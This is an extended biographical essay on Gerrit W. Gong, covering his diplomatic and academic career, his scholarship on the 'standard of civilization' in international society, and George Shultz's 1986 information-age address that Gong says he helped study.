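# Gerrit W. Gong: from Asia scholar and diplomat to Latter-day Saint apostle and commentator on AI

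## Who is Gerrit W. Gong, and what posts has he held?

Gerrit Walter Gong (born December 23, 1953) is an American religious leader and a former diplomat, scholar of international relations and university administrator. Since March 2018 he has belonged to the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, a governing body of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Utah-based church long known to outsiders as the Mormon church. Before he entered full-time church work at fifty-six, he served in the U.S. State Department in Washington and Beijing, directed Asian studies at a Washington policy institute and spent almost nine years helping to run Brigham Young University (BYU), the Church's university in Provo, Utah.

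Since 2025 Gong has spoken and written often about artificial intelligence, and he presents his earlier career as part of the background to his views. In *AI is not value–neutral*, Gong (2026) traced his interest in the subject to his work as a young scholar and then at the State Department. The posts he has held are fairly easy to establish, but some of the dates and titles are harder because the published biographies contradict one another in small ways. A few of the contradictions concern the jobs he cites.

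### California, Provo and Oxford

Gong has a bachelor's degree from BYU and two graduate degrees from Oxford, none of them in physics. His parents met at Stanford University, and he grew up nearby in Palo Alto. In *Faith, Ethics, and Human Dignity in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to an interfaith council in Istanbul, Gong (2025) said that he grew up in Silicon Valley. He added that his father, Walter Gong, had written a physics text called *Mechanics* with William Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize as co-inventor of the transistor.

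Gong's biographies differ on where he was born. The official biography, *Gerrit W. Gong*, from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, lists Redwood City. *Biographic Sketch*, a profile from his Washington years on the website of the Institute for Corean-American Studies, lists Palo Alto, a few miles away. Redwood City is the safer choice because BYU's profile also lists it.

He seems to have entered BYU in 1971. Kirk Magleby, a college friend, recalled in Book of Mormon Resources' *Elder Gerrit W. Gong* (2018) that they finished their freshman year in mid-1972 and then left on missions, the full-time preaching that many young Latter-day Saints do. Magleby went to Peru and Gong to Taiwan. Ensign College, a Church school in Salt Lake City, identifies Gong's posting as the Taiwan Taipei Mission. According to Magleby, the work was not easy for Gong because he looked Chinese but was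 not a native speaker. The university's profile, BYU Speeches' *Gerrit W. Gong*, puts his BYU studies after the mission. The two accounts are consistent if he started his degree before he left and finished it after he returned, as was common.

After returning to Provo from Taiwan, Gong gave Sunday evening talks on Taiwanese culture to missionaries about to leave for the island. Magleby remembered that the talks centered on filial piety, the Chinese ideal of honoring one's parents and ancestors. Gong graduated summa cum laude in 1977 with a bachelor of arts in Asian and university studies. He then studied international relations at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, which funds foreign students at the university.

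Gong received a master of philosophy degree from Oxford in 1979. The date of his doctorate is less certain. The Church's biography gives 1981, while some other accounts give 1980. The dates might differ because a candidate can finish the examination one year and receive the degree the next, though no biography offers this explanation. The Church's date is more likely to be right, because Gong helps lead the Church and its staff updated the biography in July 2025.

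### The State Department and Beijing

The record has no dated entries for Gong between his doctorate and 1985. He held research and teaching posts at Oxford, Georgetown and the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, some possibly in those years, but the biographies don't date them.

In 1985 he became special assistant to the under secretary of state for political affairs, the department's senior career officer. Gong's own career summary, in a note to the Istanbul speech, lists the post as "Special Assistant to the Undersecretary of State", and the official biography agrees. BYU News' *Secretary of education asks BYU's Gerrit Gong to serve on national advisory* and Pacific Forum's *Gerrit Gong*, a profile by a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, specify the under secretary for political affairs. Some accounts instead make him special assistant to the secretary of state, who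 heads the whole department. The confusion may have arisen because George Shultz, then the secretary, gave Gong an assignment on diplomacy in the information age.

A special assistant is an aide to one senior official, close to decisions but without a bureau to run, so later profiles that describe Gong simply as a former State Department official don't mean that he ran one. He also worked at the American Institute in Taiwan, through which the United States has dealt with the island since it switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, and was a consultant to the Policy Planning Staff, the department's long-range planning group. No dates are given for either job, and his official biography omits both jobs.

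His next dated post was as special assistant to the U.S. ambassador in Beijing, starting in 1987. The biographies seem at first to conflict about 1989. The Church's biography places him at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, from that year. The ICAS biography places him in China "during the Tiananmen period", which refers to the mass protests in the Beijing square in spring 1989 and the army's killing of demonstrators on the night of June 3 to 4.

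The ambassadors' dates help to resolve this. Gong has written that he served two ambassadors in Beijing. ADST's *A Dissident for Dinner* (2015), part of an oral-history collection on American diplomacy, lists Winston Lord as ambassador from 1985 to 1989, and James Lilley held the post from 1989 to 1991. Gong arrived in 1987, so he must have stayed into Lilley's term. In ADST's *The June 4 Massacre in Tiananmen Square, 1989* (2013), Lilley recalled sitting with Lord in a Washington club and watching the crowds in the square on television, so the protests had begun before Lilley took up his duties in China. Gong was therefore very probably in Beijing for at least part of that spring, and he moved to CSIS later that year. None of the biographies gives the month he left, and the phrase "the Tiananmen period" is too loose to establish that he was in the city on the night of the killings.

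In February 1989, during Lord's last months as ambassador, Gong was executive officer for President George H. W. Bush's visit to China. The trip is now best known for its farewell banquet, to which the Americans had invited the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi. Gong had also traveled to China, Hong Kong and Japan as personal adviser to Warren Burger, the Chief Justice of the United States. ICAS gives no year for that tour but describes it as an "official visit," which suggests Burger was still in office. He retired from the Supreme Court in 1986, so the tour probably came before Gong's posting to Beijing.

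### Twelve years at CSIS

Gong directed the Asian Studies Program at CSIS from 1989, and at some point he also took the Freeman Chair in China Studies, the institute's senior position on China. He now refers to these two posts when he describes himself as its former "Asia Director and China Chair". He remained at CSIS, his longest secular job, until he moved to Utah in 2001.

As director of a program at a private institute, Gong could influence policy by briefing officials and arguing with them, but he did not make it. He testified before Congress on East Asian issues, including relations between China and Taiwan and the future of Hong Kong, which Britain was due to return to China in 1997. He served as executive director for delegations of business executives and members of Congress traveling to Asia. He also wrote and edited books on international relations and Asian security.

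Gong has summed up this part of his life as "20 years in Washington, D.C.," a round figure that covers the whole period from his doctorate in 1981 to his move to BYU in 2001. That period includes his posting to Beijing, which lasted about two years, and the early 1980s, for which the biographies give no dated job.

### Brigham Young University and accreditation

In July 2001 BYU's president, Merrill J. Bateman, appointed Gong assistant to the president for planning and assessment. Y Magazine's *Campus Notes* reported that the post carried a seat on the President's Council, the group of senior administrators around the president, and that Gong succeeded Addie Fuhriman, a former dean of graduate studies who had retired that summer. He held the post until April 2010, which is eight years and nine months, though he gives the figure as ten years.

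One duty of the planning and assessment post is managing the university's accreditation, as Bateman's successor, Cecil O. Samuelson, explained in BYU News' *James D. Gordon III appointed Assistant to the President at BYU*, which announced the appointment of the law professor who followed Gong. Accreditation is the American system for vouching for the quality of colleges, and it relies on private agencies rather than government inspections. An agency sets standards, the college writes a long study of how well it meets them, and a team from similar institutions reads the study, visits the campus and reports to the agency, which then decides whether to accredit the college.

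Gong led BYU through a full round of accreditation, its first since 1996. Work began around the end of 2003, with separate committees responsible for the nine standards the self-study had to cover. In May 2005 Sandra Elman, the head of the accrediting agency, spoke to about 150 deans, directors and department chairs in Provo. She advised them to look for "problematic areas of concern", since the reviewers would not expect perfection, according to BYU News' *Thorough analysis essential to successful self-study, BYU leaders told*. Gong asked faculty, staff and students to read the draft and respond. In March 2006 he presented the findings of the finished 255-page report, including weaknesses, to legislators, city officials and religious leaders. A fourteen-person review team arrived on April 5 for three days, according to BYU News' *Northwest Accreditation team to visit BYU campus April 5-7*.

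During the same period he sat on the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity, which Rod Paige, the U.S. Secretary of Education, had asked him to join for a three-year term. The law required the committee's fifteen members to represent higher education or know it well. The committee met about twice a year and advised the secretary on which accrediting agencies the government should recognize, according to the U.S. Department of Education's website. Colleges need accreditation from a recognized agency to take part in federal aid programs, so if an agency loses recognition, its accreditation no longer qualifies colleges for those funds.

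Some biographies wrongly place Gong's committee service before he came to BYU. The university's announcement of the appointment is undated, but it describes him as already a member of the President's Council. Paige was secretary from 2001 to early 2005, and Gong is not among the members listed in the U.S. Department of Education's *National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity; Notice of Members* (2007). If he served out his three years, he was for some of that time advising the government on accrediting agencies while preparing his own university for inspection by one of them. This was not unusual, as the 2007 list includes many college presidents. But it meant he knew from both sides how an outside body writes standards and tests institutions against them, well before he proposed something similar for AI systems.

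### Seventy and apostle

Lay members lead Latter-day Saint congregations without pay, alongside their jobs, and Gong did so for years. He served as a bishop, who heads a single congregation; a stake president, who oversees a group of congregations; and an area seventy, who helps supervise a wider region. He began full-time ministry on April 3, 2010, when he became a General Authority Seventy. The Seventies rank below the apostles and carry out much of the Church's administration under their direction, often by overseeing one part of the world.

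From 2011 to 2015, Gong served in the three-man presidency of the Church's Asia Area, based in Hong Kong, first as a counselor and from August 2013 as president. It was an obvious assignment for a former China specialist who had served a mission in Taiwan. On October 6, 2015, he joined the Presidency of the Seventy, the small group that directs the other Seventies, and he moved back to the United States around the end of the year. He then supervised the Church's northeastern area in North America and sat on the board that governs BYU and the Church's other schools.

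Gong became an apostle on March 31, 2018, when members at the Church's general conference sustained him by raising their hands in support. Ulisses Soares of Brazil joined the Quorum the same day. KSL's *Elder Gerrit W. Gong becomes first Chinese-American LDS apostle* reported the milestone, and he was also the first apostle of Asian descent.

The Quorum of the Twelve is the Church's second-highest body, after the First Presidency, which is made up of the Church's president and his counselors. Apostles normally serve for life, and members accept them as "prophets, seers, and revelators", so a Latter-day Saint who hears Gong speak about AI is listening to one of the faith's most senior teachers. That does not make his words Church policy. The Church has separate written principles for its own use of AI, which Gong helped introduce to its leaders and workforce. In Istanbul, where he was representing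 the Church, he thanked its AI working group for its help but added that he remained "personally responsible for these remarks". His office carries no authority over what listeners outside the faith should believe, so they can judge his remarks by his arguments and whatever expertise he brought from Oxford, the State Department and CSIS.

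## What did Gong argue as a scholar of international relations?

Gong's main scholarly work is *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society*, a history based on his Oxford research, which Clarendon Press published in 1984. He wanted to explain how countries outside Europe gained equal standing with European ones. In 1800 the European powers used a body of law and diplomatic custom mainly among themselves. By the second half of the twentieth century almost every government used it. Gong argued that for much of the time in between, Europeans applied a standard of "civilization" to decide which countries were full members of their society of states. To meet it, countries such as China, Japan and Siam (now Thailand) had to compromise or give up their own standards of civilization.

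### The English School

The book belongs to the English School, a group of scholars who think of states as forming a society. Hedley Bull, one of its leading figures, distinguished an international society from an international system. States form a system when they have enough contact that each has to take the others into account. They form a society when they also recognize some common interests and values, consider themselves bound by the same rules, and run institutions such as diplomacy together. According to E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies*, Bull thought the European states, with their common religion and culture, had a different kind of relationship with one another than with the Ottoman Empire.

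The School defined itself partly against realism, the theory that states compete for power with no law above them. Its members replied that states do follow some rules and procedures in practice, as Suzuki (2005) explains in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*. But someone has to decide which states belong to such a society. Bull and Adam Watson edited a broad history of how the European society spread, published the same year as Gong's book. Gong concentrated on the terms of entry, which he compared to those of a club.

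In Gong's account, the standard of civilization solved two problems for Europeans: how to protect the lives, liberty and property of their citizens in distant countries, and how to decide which of those countries had legal standing. Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, follows Gong in calling these the practical and the philosophical problem. Under the standard, European states required other governments to treat Westerners according to Western law and withheld full recognition until they did.

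Gong thought that Europeans had long held an unspoken idea of their own civilization and gave it explicit legal content in the nineteenth century. He quoted the lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, who held that from the middle of the century this standard had "crystallised into a rule of customary international law". Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, so the standard could bind countries without being written into a treaty.

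### The five requirements

The Australian legal scholar Lyndel Prott listed the requirements in a review of the book, Prott (1987), *The Standard of 'Civilization'*. In its most developed form, the standard required that a state:

1. guarantee basic rights (life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, trade and religion), especially to foreigners;
2. have an organized bureaucracy that could run the country fairly efficiently and arrange its defense;
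3. obey generally accepted international law, including the laws of war, and provide courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike;
4. keep up permanent channels for diplomacy;
5. broadly conform to the customs of "civilized" states, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee, the Hindu practice of burning a widow with her husband's body.

Gong's first requirement covers more than rights for foreigners, though foreigners were the people European governments cared most about. Short summaries often mention only foreigners' rights.

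The fifth requirement is the vaguest, and it shows most plainly why Gong called the logic circular. Europeans measured civilization by their own liberal norms, so a country with different norms was uncivilized by definition. Polygamy counted as uncivilized under this requirement, a charge that Gong's own Latter-day Saint church had also faced. The church began to give up plural marriage in 1890, under pressure from the U.S. government.

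A trace of the standard survives in the statute of the International Court of Justice, which lists "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" among the sources of international law. The phrase now embarrasses lawyers, but Prott thought it was one reason for them to read Gong.

### How Japan gained admission

Gong gave most space to China, Japan and Siam, and covered Russia, the Ottoman Empire and Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) more briefly. Japan is the easiest case to follow because it went from unequal treaties to full membership in international society in about forty years.

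Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American gunships in 1853, and Japan signed a treaty of friendship the next year. Townsend Harris, the U.S. consul general, then negotiated a commercial treaty, which the two countries signed in 1858. *The 'standard of civilization' in international law* (Shahabuddin, 2019) describes three of its clauses that the Japanese came to resent. The first limited Japan's freedom to set tariffs. The second gave the United States most-favored-nation treatment, so any concession Japan made to another power also went to the Americans, with no matching promise to Japan. The third gave Americans extraterritoriality, exempting them from Japanese courts. Harris kept citing the law of nations to support his demands, though the Japanese negotiators hardly knew what he was referring to.

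Under extraterritoriality, a Western merchant accused of a crime in Japan went before his own country's consul. Western governments justified this by saying they couldn't leave their citizens to the courts of a country they considered uncivilized. The arrangement also created pressure for reform. Fidler points out that local businesses had to compete with foreigners working under different rules, so merchants in China, for example, lobbied their government to change the law.

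In December 1871 Japan sent a mission under Iwakura Tomomi to ask the Western powers for better treaty terms. The U.S. secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, was sympathetic but did nothing. European governments answered that the most-favored-nation clauses in their own unequal treaties automatically entitled them to whatever the Americans gained from a new treaty, and that they meant to keep their old privileges as well. In Berlin in March 1873, Otto von Bismarck told the visitors over dinner that great powers used the law of nations when it suited them and turned to force when it didn't. *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* (Lai 2014) treats the trip as a turning point, after which Japan's leaders came to see international law less as just principles and more as a tool.

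They set about meeting the European requirements anyway. In the 1880s and 1890s Japan adopted a constitution modeled on Prussia's and, with help from foreign experts, wrote new criminal, civil and procedural codes. On July 16, 1894, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan in five years, and within a year other Western powers had signed similar treaties.

Japan went to war with China about two weeks after the British treaty, and its government treated the war partly as a chance to show that it followed international law. The emperor promised to do so in his declaration of war, and legal advisers accompanied the forces. After the war, two of those advisers, Ariga Nagao and Takahashi Sakue, published accounts in French and English of how well Japan had behaved. But Japanese troops had killed civilians for days after taking Port Arthur in November 1894. Thomas Holland, a professor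 of international law at Oxford, condemned the massacre in a lecture soon after the war, but concluded that Japan had otherwise kept to the laws of war in a manner "worthy of the most civilized nations of Western Europe".

The consular courts in Japan closed in 1899, and Britain allied with the country in 1902. Foreign powers kept the right to hold such courts in China until 1943.

The order of events mostly supports Gong. Japan reformed its law and then got its treaties revised. The British agreement came before Japan defeated China, so that victory can't explain the agreement. But Holland's verdict shows how far Europeans could bend the standard when they wanted to, because the laws of war were part of the third requirement and he knew Japan had badly broken them.

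### Was there really a standard?

Lai argues that Gong "went too far" in claiming that Europeans had an explicit standard. He found that lawyers of the time used the word "civilization" constantly but couldn't define it. Thomas Walker called the term "purely relative". Thomas Lawrence thought that some degree of civilization was the first condition of membership, but said that the amount was difficult to fix and that the powers should judge each case on its merits. The lawyers also disagreed about procedure. Walker wanted formal recognition of a new member, William Hall thought an express act of accession unnecessary, and Lawrence thought it enough if the most important powers agreed.

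Lai concludes that there was a discourse of civilization but no standard. The discourse mattered because it justified colonial rule and gave other countries some hope of escaping unequal treaties, but no government could know in advance what would be enough to qualify as civilized. Japan did well because it understood this and tried to look beyond criticism in every respect. Chinese officials did worse partly because they depended on translations by an American missionary, W. A. P. Martin, who made international law sound like a just natural order.

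The abstract of *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014) also says that nobody codified the criteria, but it still treats the standard as real. In practice, Europeans measured others against whatever forms of government prevailed in Europe at the time. Gong's list seems best read in this way, as a good summary of what European governments usually asked for, and Japan's reforms match it closely. It is less convincing as a rule they applied consistently, and Lai is right that the book could leave readers thinking admission was more orderly than it was.

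Gong had earlier disagreed with the legal historian Charles Alexandrowicz about where the standard came from. In the 1970s Alexandrowicz had blamed positivism, the view that international law comes only from what states agree to and do. Before the nineteenth century, many jurists had derived the law from nature or from God's will, so in principle it covered all peoples. Alexandrowicz argued that positivism shrank it into a European system that discriminated against everyone else. Gong replied that the notion of civilization was centuries older than the positivist lawyers. He also doubted whether the earlier universal family of nations had ever existed outside "the conceptions of European theorists". That doubt is fair, but it doesn't show that positivism played no part. The legal scholar Antony Anghie later took a view close to Alexandrowicz's, and Lai, who criticizes Anghie on motives, still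 finds that positivism and the talk of civilization supported each other.

### Coercion and empire

Suzuki makes a broader criticism in *Japan's socialization into janus-faced European International Society* (2005), arguing that the English School made the growth of international society look too benign. He says the School paid little attention to non-European views and tended to portray international society as a force for order. In his account, members of European international society offered rules and restraint to one another but coerced countries they considered uncivilized, and Japan learned to do both. In the mid-1870s, while still trying to get out of its own unequal treaties, Japan used warships to impose a similar treaty on Korea.

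This is hard to fit into an account centered on entry requirements, because conquest isn't one of the five requirements. Suzuki therefore puts imperialism at the center of *Civilization and Empire*. Shahabuddin adds that Japan had its own ideas about superior and inferior peoples long before Perry arrived. Its rulers had borrowed a Chinese view of the world as a civilized center surrounded by barbarians, and had used it to claim superiority over Korea. He argues that Japanese scholars adopted the European standard for practical reasons and soon used it to justify empire.

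The criticism applies to Gong only in part. He acknowledged the force involved, describing how Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking from China in 1842 by threatening to bombard the city, and how the treaty fixed low tariffs and gave foreigners extraterritoriality. He also treated the disappearance of the older Asian standards as a loss. Scholars have since used his concept to criticize the School's neglect of colonialism, which suggests the book did not simply defend the process. Even so, describing the standard as a test for admission naturally draws more attention to the countries that eventually passed than to those that Europeans colonized outright.

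Prott raised a related legal point about the mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that the League of Nations assigned to other powers after the First World War. The League called their welfare a "sacred trust of civilization". In a 1966 case about South West Africa, now Namibia, the International Court of Justice ruled that this trust was a moral idea with no legal force of its own, and Gong accepted the ruling. Prott thought Gong should have given more weight to the dissenting judges, some of whom argued that the meaning of such a concept could develop over time.

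### The standard after 1945

By the middle of the twentieth century the old standard had fallen into disrepute. European powers had called one another barbarians in the First World War, and the atrocities of the Second made their claim to superior civilization hard to defend. Colonized peoples were also demanding self-determination. Gong argued that "some standard of civilization" would still persist in any international society with both cultural diversity and a hierarchy of power. He suggested two possible successors. One was human rights, or non-discrimination, which resembled the old demand for basic rights. The other was modernity, meaning higher living standards, modern technology and perhaps a cosmopolitan culture.

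He returned to the argument in "Standards of Civilization Today", his chapter in *Globalization and Civilizations*. By 2002 he was writing that the processes by which an international system sets its standards "are continuing ones" (quoted in E-International Relations). This restated the 1984 book's claim in more general terms. It makes his theory less dependent on the nineteenth-century list, but it doesn't answer the critics who say that the old standard was never clear.

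Other scholars have taken up the idea of a successor standard. Fidler argued in 2001 that it had already arrived and was more demanding than the old one. A nineteenth-century government mainly had to protect foreigners and keep its agreements, and could treat its own people much as it liked. Now human rights law covers everyone in a country, trade law reaches deep into its economy, and other governments may question its legitimacy if it isn't democratic. Scholars often cite the European Union's entry criteria as an example, since candidates must meet political and economic conditions that existing members set. Xiaoming Zhang has considered what a new Western-made standard means for a rising China, while Zheng (2025) discusses an essay in which the historian Perry Anderson uses the concept to expose imperialism in the foundations of international law.

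The comparison has limits. A country can withdraw its application to join the European Union, but nineteenth-century China could not withdraw from the Treaty of Nanking. Human rights also protect people against their own governments, while the old standard offered very little such protection. Still, the comparison identifies a real difficulty. Gong ended his book by asking how the world could set and spread common norms "without infringing on legitimate cultural sovereignty". Prott admired the question but complained that the book gave little idea of where to look for an answer.

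### Memory, Taiwan and Korea

At CSIS, Gong studied the legacy in Asia of the wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. His books on the subject include *Remembering and Forgetting: The Legacy of War and Peace in East Asia* and *Memory and History in East and Southeast Asia: Issues of Identity in International Relations*. He also produced a volume with Victor Teo on identity, memory and nationalism in relations between China and Japan. A common theme is that the way a nation remembers a war becomes part of its identity, and so affects how it deals with its neighbors long afterward.

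Suzuki gives an example of how this happens. When the leaders of Japan and China met in St. Petersburg in 2003, both spoke of two thousand years of friendship and passed quickly over the period of war. But at home, Japanese revisionists objected to teaching children about the country's imperial record because they thought it weakened patriotism, and cabinet ministers visited the Yasukuni shrine, which honors Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. The Chinese government used the history of Japanese aggression to stir up patriotic feeling and strengthen its legitimacy. Suzuki observes that such campaigns work only if the public is receptive, so leaders can't have invented the grievance from nothing. Once they have encouraged it, they may find it harder to compromise.

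The contest over memory began early, with accounts of the massacre at Port Arthur. Ariga admitted in his account seeing about two thousand bodies but claimed that only about five hundred were noncombatants. The Chinese writer Zheng Guanying put together an illustrated pamphlet about the massacre from an American journalist's letter. Lai reports that no copy of the pamphlet can be found, whereas the books by Ariga and Takahashi are in many university libraries.

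Gong's other CSIS volumes dealt more directly with the policy questions of the day. They include *Taiwan Strait Dilemmas*, on Chinese, Taiwanese and U.S. policy, and two books on the Korean peninsula, produced with Seizaburo Sato and Tae Hwan Ok. His testimony to Congress on Hong Kong and Taiwan also connects directly to his first book. Britain had acquired Hong Kong Island through the Treaty of Nanking, so the handover undid part of a settlement he had studied at Oxford. Taiwan fits his theory less easily. The United States withdrew recognition in 1979 because it wanted relations with Beijing, even though the island still had a working government, courts and foreign trade.

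## What did his State Department work on the information age involve?

In his Istanbul speech of July 2025, Gong said that George Shultz, the U.S. secretary of state from 1982 to 1989, had once assigned him to help "discern the shape, scope, and consequences for diplomacy in the information age". People in the 1980s used "information age" for an economy and politics reshaped by computers, satellites and rapid data flows. Gong's wording comes almost directly from the title of an address that Shultz gave to Stanford University alumni in Paris in early 1986, *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. Gong cites the address in a note and has pointed to no other document from the assignment. It is therefore the best starting point for understanding that work, though nothing published shows that he wrote any of it.

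### How good is the evidence?

The accounts of the assignment all seem to go back to Gong himself. He repeated the story in a note to *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the speech he gave in Rome that October. Church News' *AI needs 'moral grounding and moral compass,' Elder Gong says* (2025) reported that Shultz had assigned him to study how the information age affected diplomacy, but the newspaper belongs to the Church and gave no source. An unsigned online summary of one of his later messages, *Faith, Dignity & Human Flourishing*, describes him as helping to research a State Department study. These versions are compatible, but helping a secretary of state think about a subject is a less defined task than researching a study, which would normally produce a report.

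The biography ICAS published covers his State Department years in some detail but omits this assignment. The omission is only weak evidence against his account, since people looking up a China specialist had little reason to care about the assignment.

Shultz himself was clearly interested in the subject. Richard Solomon, who took over the department's Policy Planning Staff in 1986, recalled that Shultz had given several speeches on it in 1985 and 1986 (Solomon, Wriston and Shultz, *Keynote Addresses from the Virtual Diplomacy Conference*). At the same conference, a 1997 meeting on technology and foreign affairs, Katharine Graham of the *Washington Post* said in her *Introduction of George Shultz* that as secretary he had "stimulated the government to assess" what the information revolution meant for foreign policy. That effort would have needed staff, and Gong, then an aide to the under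 secretary for political affairs, could plausibly have worked on it.

Shultz recalled the address in his own talk that evening, *Diplomacy in the Information Age*, but he didn't mention Gong or credit anyone else with helping. He dated the address to 1985, which can't be right, because in it he mentioned a television message that Mikhail Gorbachev sent to Americans on January 1, 1986. The State Department's historians have reprinted the text with notes on details such as Gorbachev's broadcast, but they don't name a drafter.

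A memo or draft with Gong's name on it could still turn up in Shultz's papers, but finding one would be slow. The Reagan Library's *Shultz, George P. Papers, 1982–1989* describes its set as photocopies with no finding aid (the inventory researchers normally use to locate a document).

Gong's claim is probably true, since it is specific and the dates fit, but how much he contributed is unclear. Shultz had been thinking about computers since at least 1961, when he co-edited a book on how they would affect management. Shultz also credited some of his ideas to Walter Wriston, the former head of Citicorp. The address is therefore safer to read as a record of the thinking around Gong at the State Department than as a statement of Gong's own views.

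### What Shultz said in Paris

Shultz began by saying that borders had always constrained everyday life and that information technology was now weakening them. An announcement in the White House Rose Garden could move the stock market in Singapore two minutes later. Governments therefore had new things to quarrel about, including satellite transmissions, space on the radio spectrum and the movement of data between countries. American computer manufacturers wanted the right to compile data in Europe, while some European governments wanted central control of it.

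Shultz then turned to national security and said, "Information is intrinsically neutral." He meant that people could use the same information for good or bad purposes, whereas Gong's later claim that AI is not value-neutral is about the choices built into a system. Shultz warned free countries not to underestimate how others might use the new technologies for repression. Terrorists could also exploit an open system, as the hijackers of a TWA airliner had done in 1985 when they used Western news coverage to reach a world audience.

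Most of the address was about freedom, though. Shultz thought innovation came from individuals willing to take risks, which gave free countries an advantage. Americans had founded over 666,000 companies the year before, and he saw the 50,000 or so that failed as a healthy sign. He also praised France's Minitel, a keyboard and screen connected to the telephone line, which gave nearly three million subscribers access to more than 1,200 databases and other services. Minitel was weaker support for his argument because France's state telephone authority had created it, rather than an entrepreneur.

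Communist governments faced what he called an "agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technological progress required and falling even farther behind the West. Most of them kept photocopiers locked up because they feared losing control over what people read, but the science of the future would depend on access to data. He added that they might not actually have a choice. China's leaders were "trying to release the talents of a billion people", and he thought their experience would be a fascinating test of whether a once-closed society could open.

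The lesson for free countries was to keep trade in information open. The United States wanted a new round of talks under GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, to cover the new technologies. Critics said Americans favored free trade because they were well placed to profit from it. Shultz replied that this was backwards, and that Americans were good at technology because they were committed to freedom.

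Other critics feared that open markets would flood smaller countries with American films and television, which they called "cultural imperialism". Shultz found this ironic and invited other countries to practice a little cultural imperialism on Americans. He thought a nation of immigrants was more exposed to foreign culture than any other, and he pointed to the Spanish International Network, which put its programs together abroad and had over 200 broadcast and cable outlets in the United States.

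The answer is good-humored but not strong. A small country worried about its own film industry gains little from knowing that Americans can watch television in Spanish. Gong had taken worries about cultural sovereignty more seriously in his 1984 book. If he contributed to the address, the final text does not reflect that concern.

Shultz also said surprisingly little in Paris about diplomacy, the subject Gong says he was given. He observed that technologies were changing even while governments negotiated over them, then moved on to trade. He discussed diplomacy in detail only in his 1997 talk. By then, he thought governments had lost their monopoly on information and officials had to react faster, with more of their work in public view. But he said CNN could not replace embassy reports, because television needed footage and covered what editors thought viewers wanted. He favored opening more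 small consulates at a time when the government was closing them.

The State Department was itself slow to adopt the new technology. Solomon blamed declining budgets and comfort with established ways of working. Gong's work doesn't seem to have changed how American diplomats did their jobs in those years.

### How the forecasts fared

Shultz predicted that computers would be 1,000 times more powerful in two decades. He gave no calculation, but the figure matches a common version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ten doublings in twenty years would multiply the number by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Doubling every eighteen months would instead give a factor of about 10,000, and doubling every three years a factor of about 100.

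The two-year figure gave a very accurate forecast for 2006. Intel's 386 processor, released in 1985, had about 275,000 transistors. The company's Core 2 Duo, released in 2006, had about 291 million, or roughly 1,060 times as many. Transistor counts are only a rough guide to what a computer can do.

He was less accurate about home computers. More than six million American homes had one when he spoke, and he cited estimates that half of all households would have one by 1990. Census surveys put the share at about 15 percent in 1989, and it didn't reach half until 2000. He also said the best technology of 1985 would soon look as obsolete as the transistor already did, an odd comparison because computer chips are made of transistors.

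He correctly predicted that trade arguments over data would grow. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. His assurance that Americans did not fear information from abroad has proved less accurate. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it.

### China's "new technological revolution"

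Chinese leaders had taken up similar ideas before Shultz spoke in Paris. On October 9, 1983, Premier Zhao Ziyang told officials that a global "New Technological Revolution" would arrive around the end of the century. Gewirtz shows in *The Futurists of Beijing* (2019) that one of Zhao's main sources was the American writer Alvin Toffler. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler had divided history into an agricultural wave, an industrial wave and a new one just beginning. Shultz and Wriston both used much the same scheme, so it is hard to trace the ideas in the Paris address to any one aide.

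Toffler's ideas appealed to Zhao because they suggested that a poor country might skip part of the industrial stage. Zhao set up two high-level groups to work out what China should do. Party conservatives saw this as dangerous. In February 1984 a central propaganda publication complained that Toffler meant his theory to replace the Marxist account of history. The authorities briefly banned his book, but as many as a million copies were in print by 1988.

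In 1986, the year of the Paris address, China began the 863 Program, a multibillion-dollar state effort in information technology, biotechnology, energy and other fields. Official histories credit it to Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader, but Gewirtz argues that Zhao and his advisers did much to shape it.

Zhao agreed with Shultz that China would fall farther behind if it missed the new technology, but he saw technology as separate from politics and didn't accept that political freedom had to come with it. The first Chinese edition of Toffler's *The Third Wave* is a small example of how officials tried to keep the two separate. The translators cut Toffler's criticisms of Marx but kept his chapter on democracy, and the publisher printed only 3,000 copies, for internal circulation.

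### Did closed societies have to open?

Shultz thought that states which tightly controlled information would fall behind economically. He thought their leaders might have to expand people's liberties to keep up, although he called this only "a glimmer of hope".

China is the obvious case against Shultz's expectation that closed societies would fall behind. The army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and Zhao lost office after opposing the use of force. The Communist Party then expanded foreign trade and investment and let in the internet, but it blocked many foreign websites and made Chinese companies censor their users. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, describe the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, as the world's largest open-source AI model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They were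 writing in a state-run newspaper, and a larger model is not necessarily a better one, but a country that can build such a model has not fallen behind in the way Shultz expected.

The best defense of Shultz is that China did open in the ways that mattered for technology. He said that closed states would need the freedoms necessary for technological advance, which are not the same as elections. Under Mao, China had almost no private business, and very few people could study abroad. The country would probably have stayed poor under those controls, and Zhao's interest in foreign ideas suggests that its leaders knew this.

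The Soviet example also supports his case. Graham, drawing on Shultz's memoir, said that Shultz had used the information revolution to help convince Soviet leaders that they would not last long unless they dealt with it. Gorbachev relaxed censorship, and the country broke up in 1991. But nationalism and a failing economy were major causes of the breakup, so it is hard to say how much information technology contributed.

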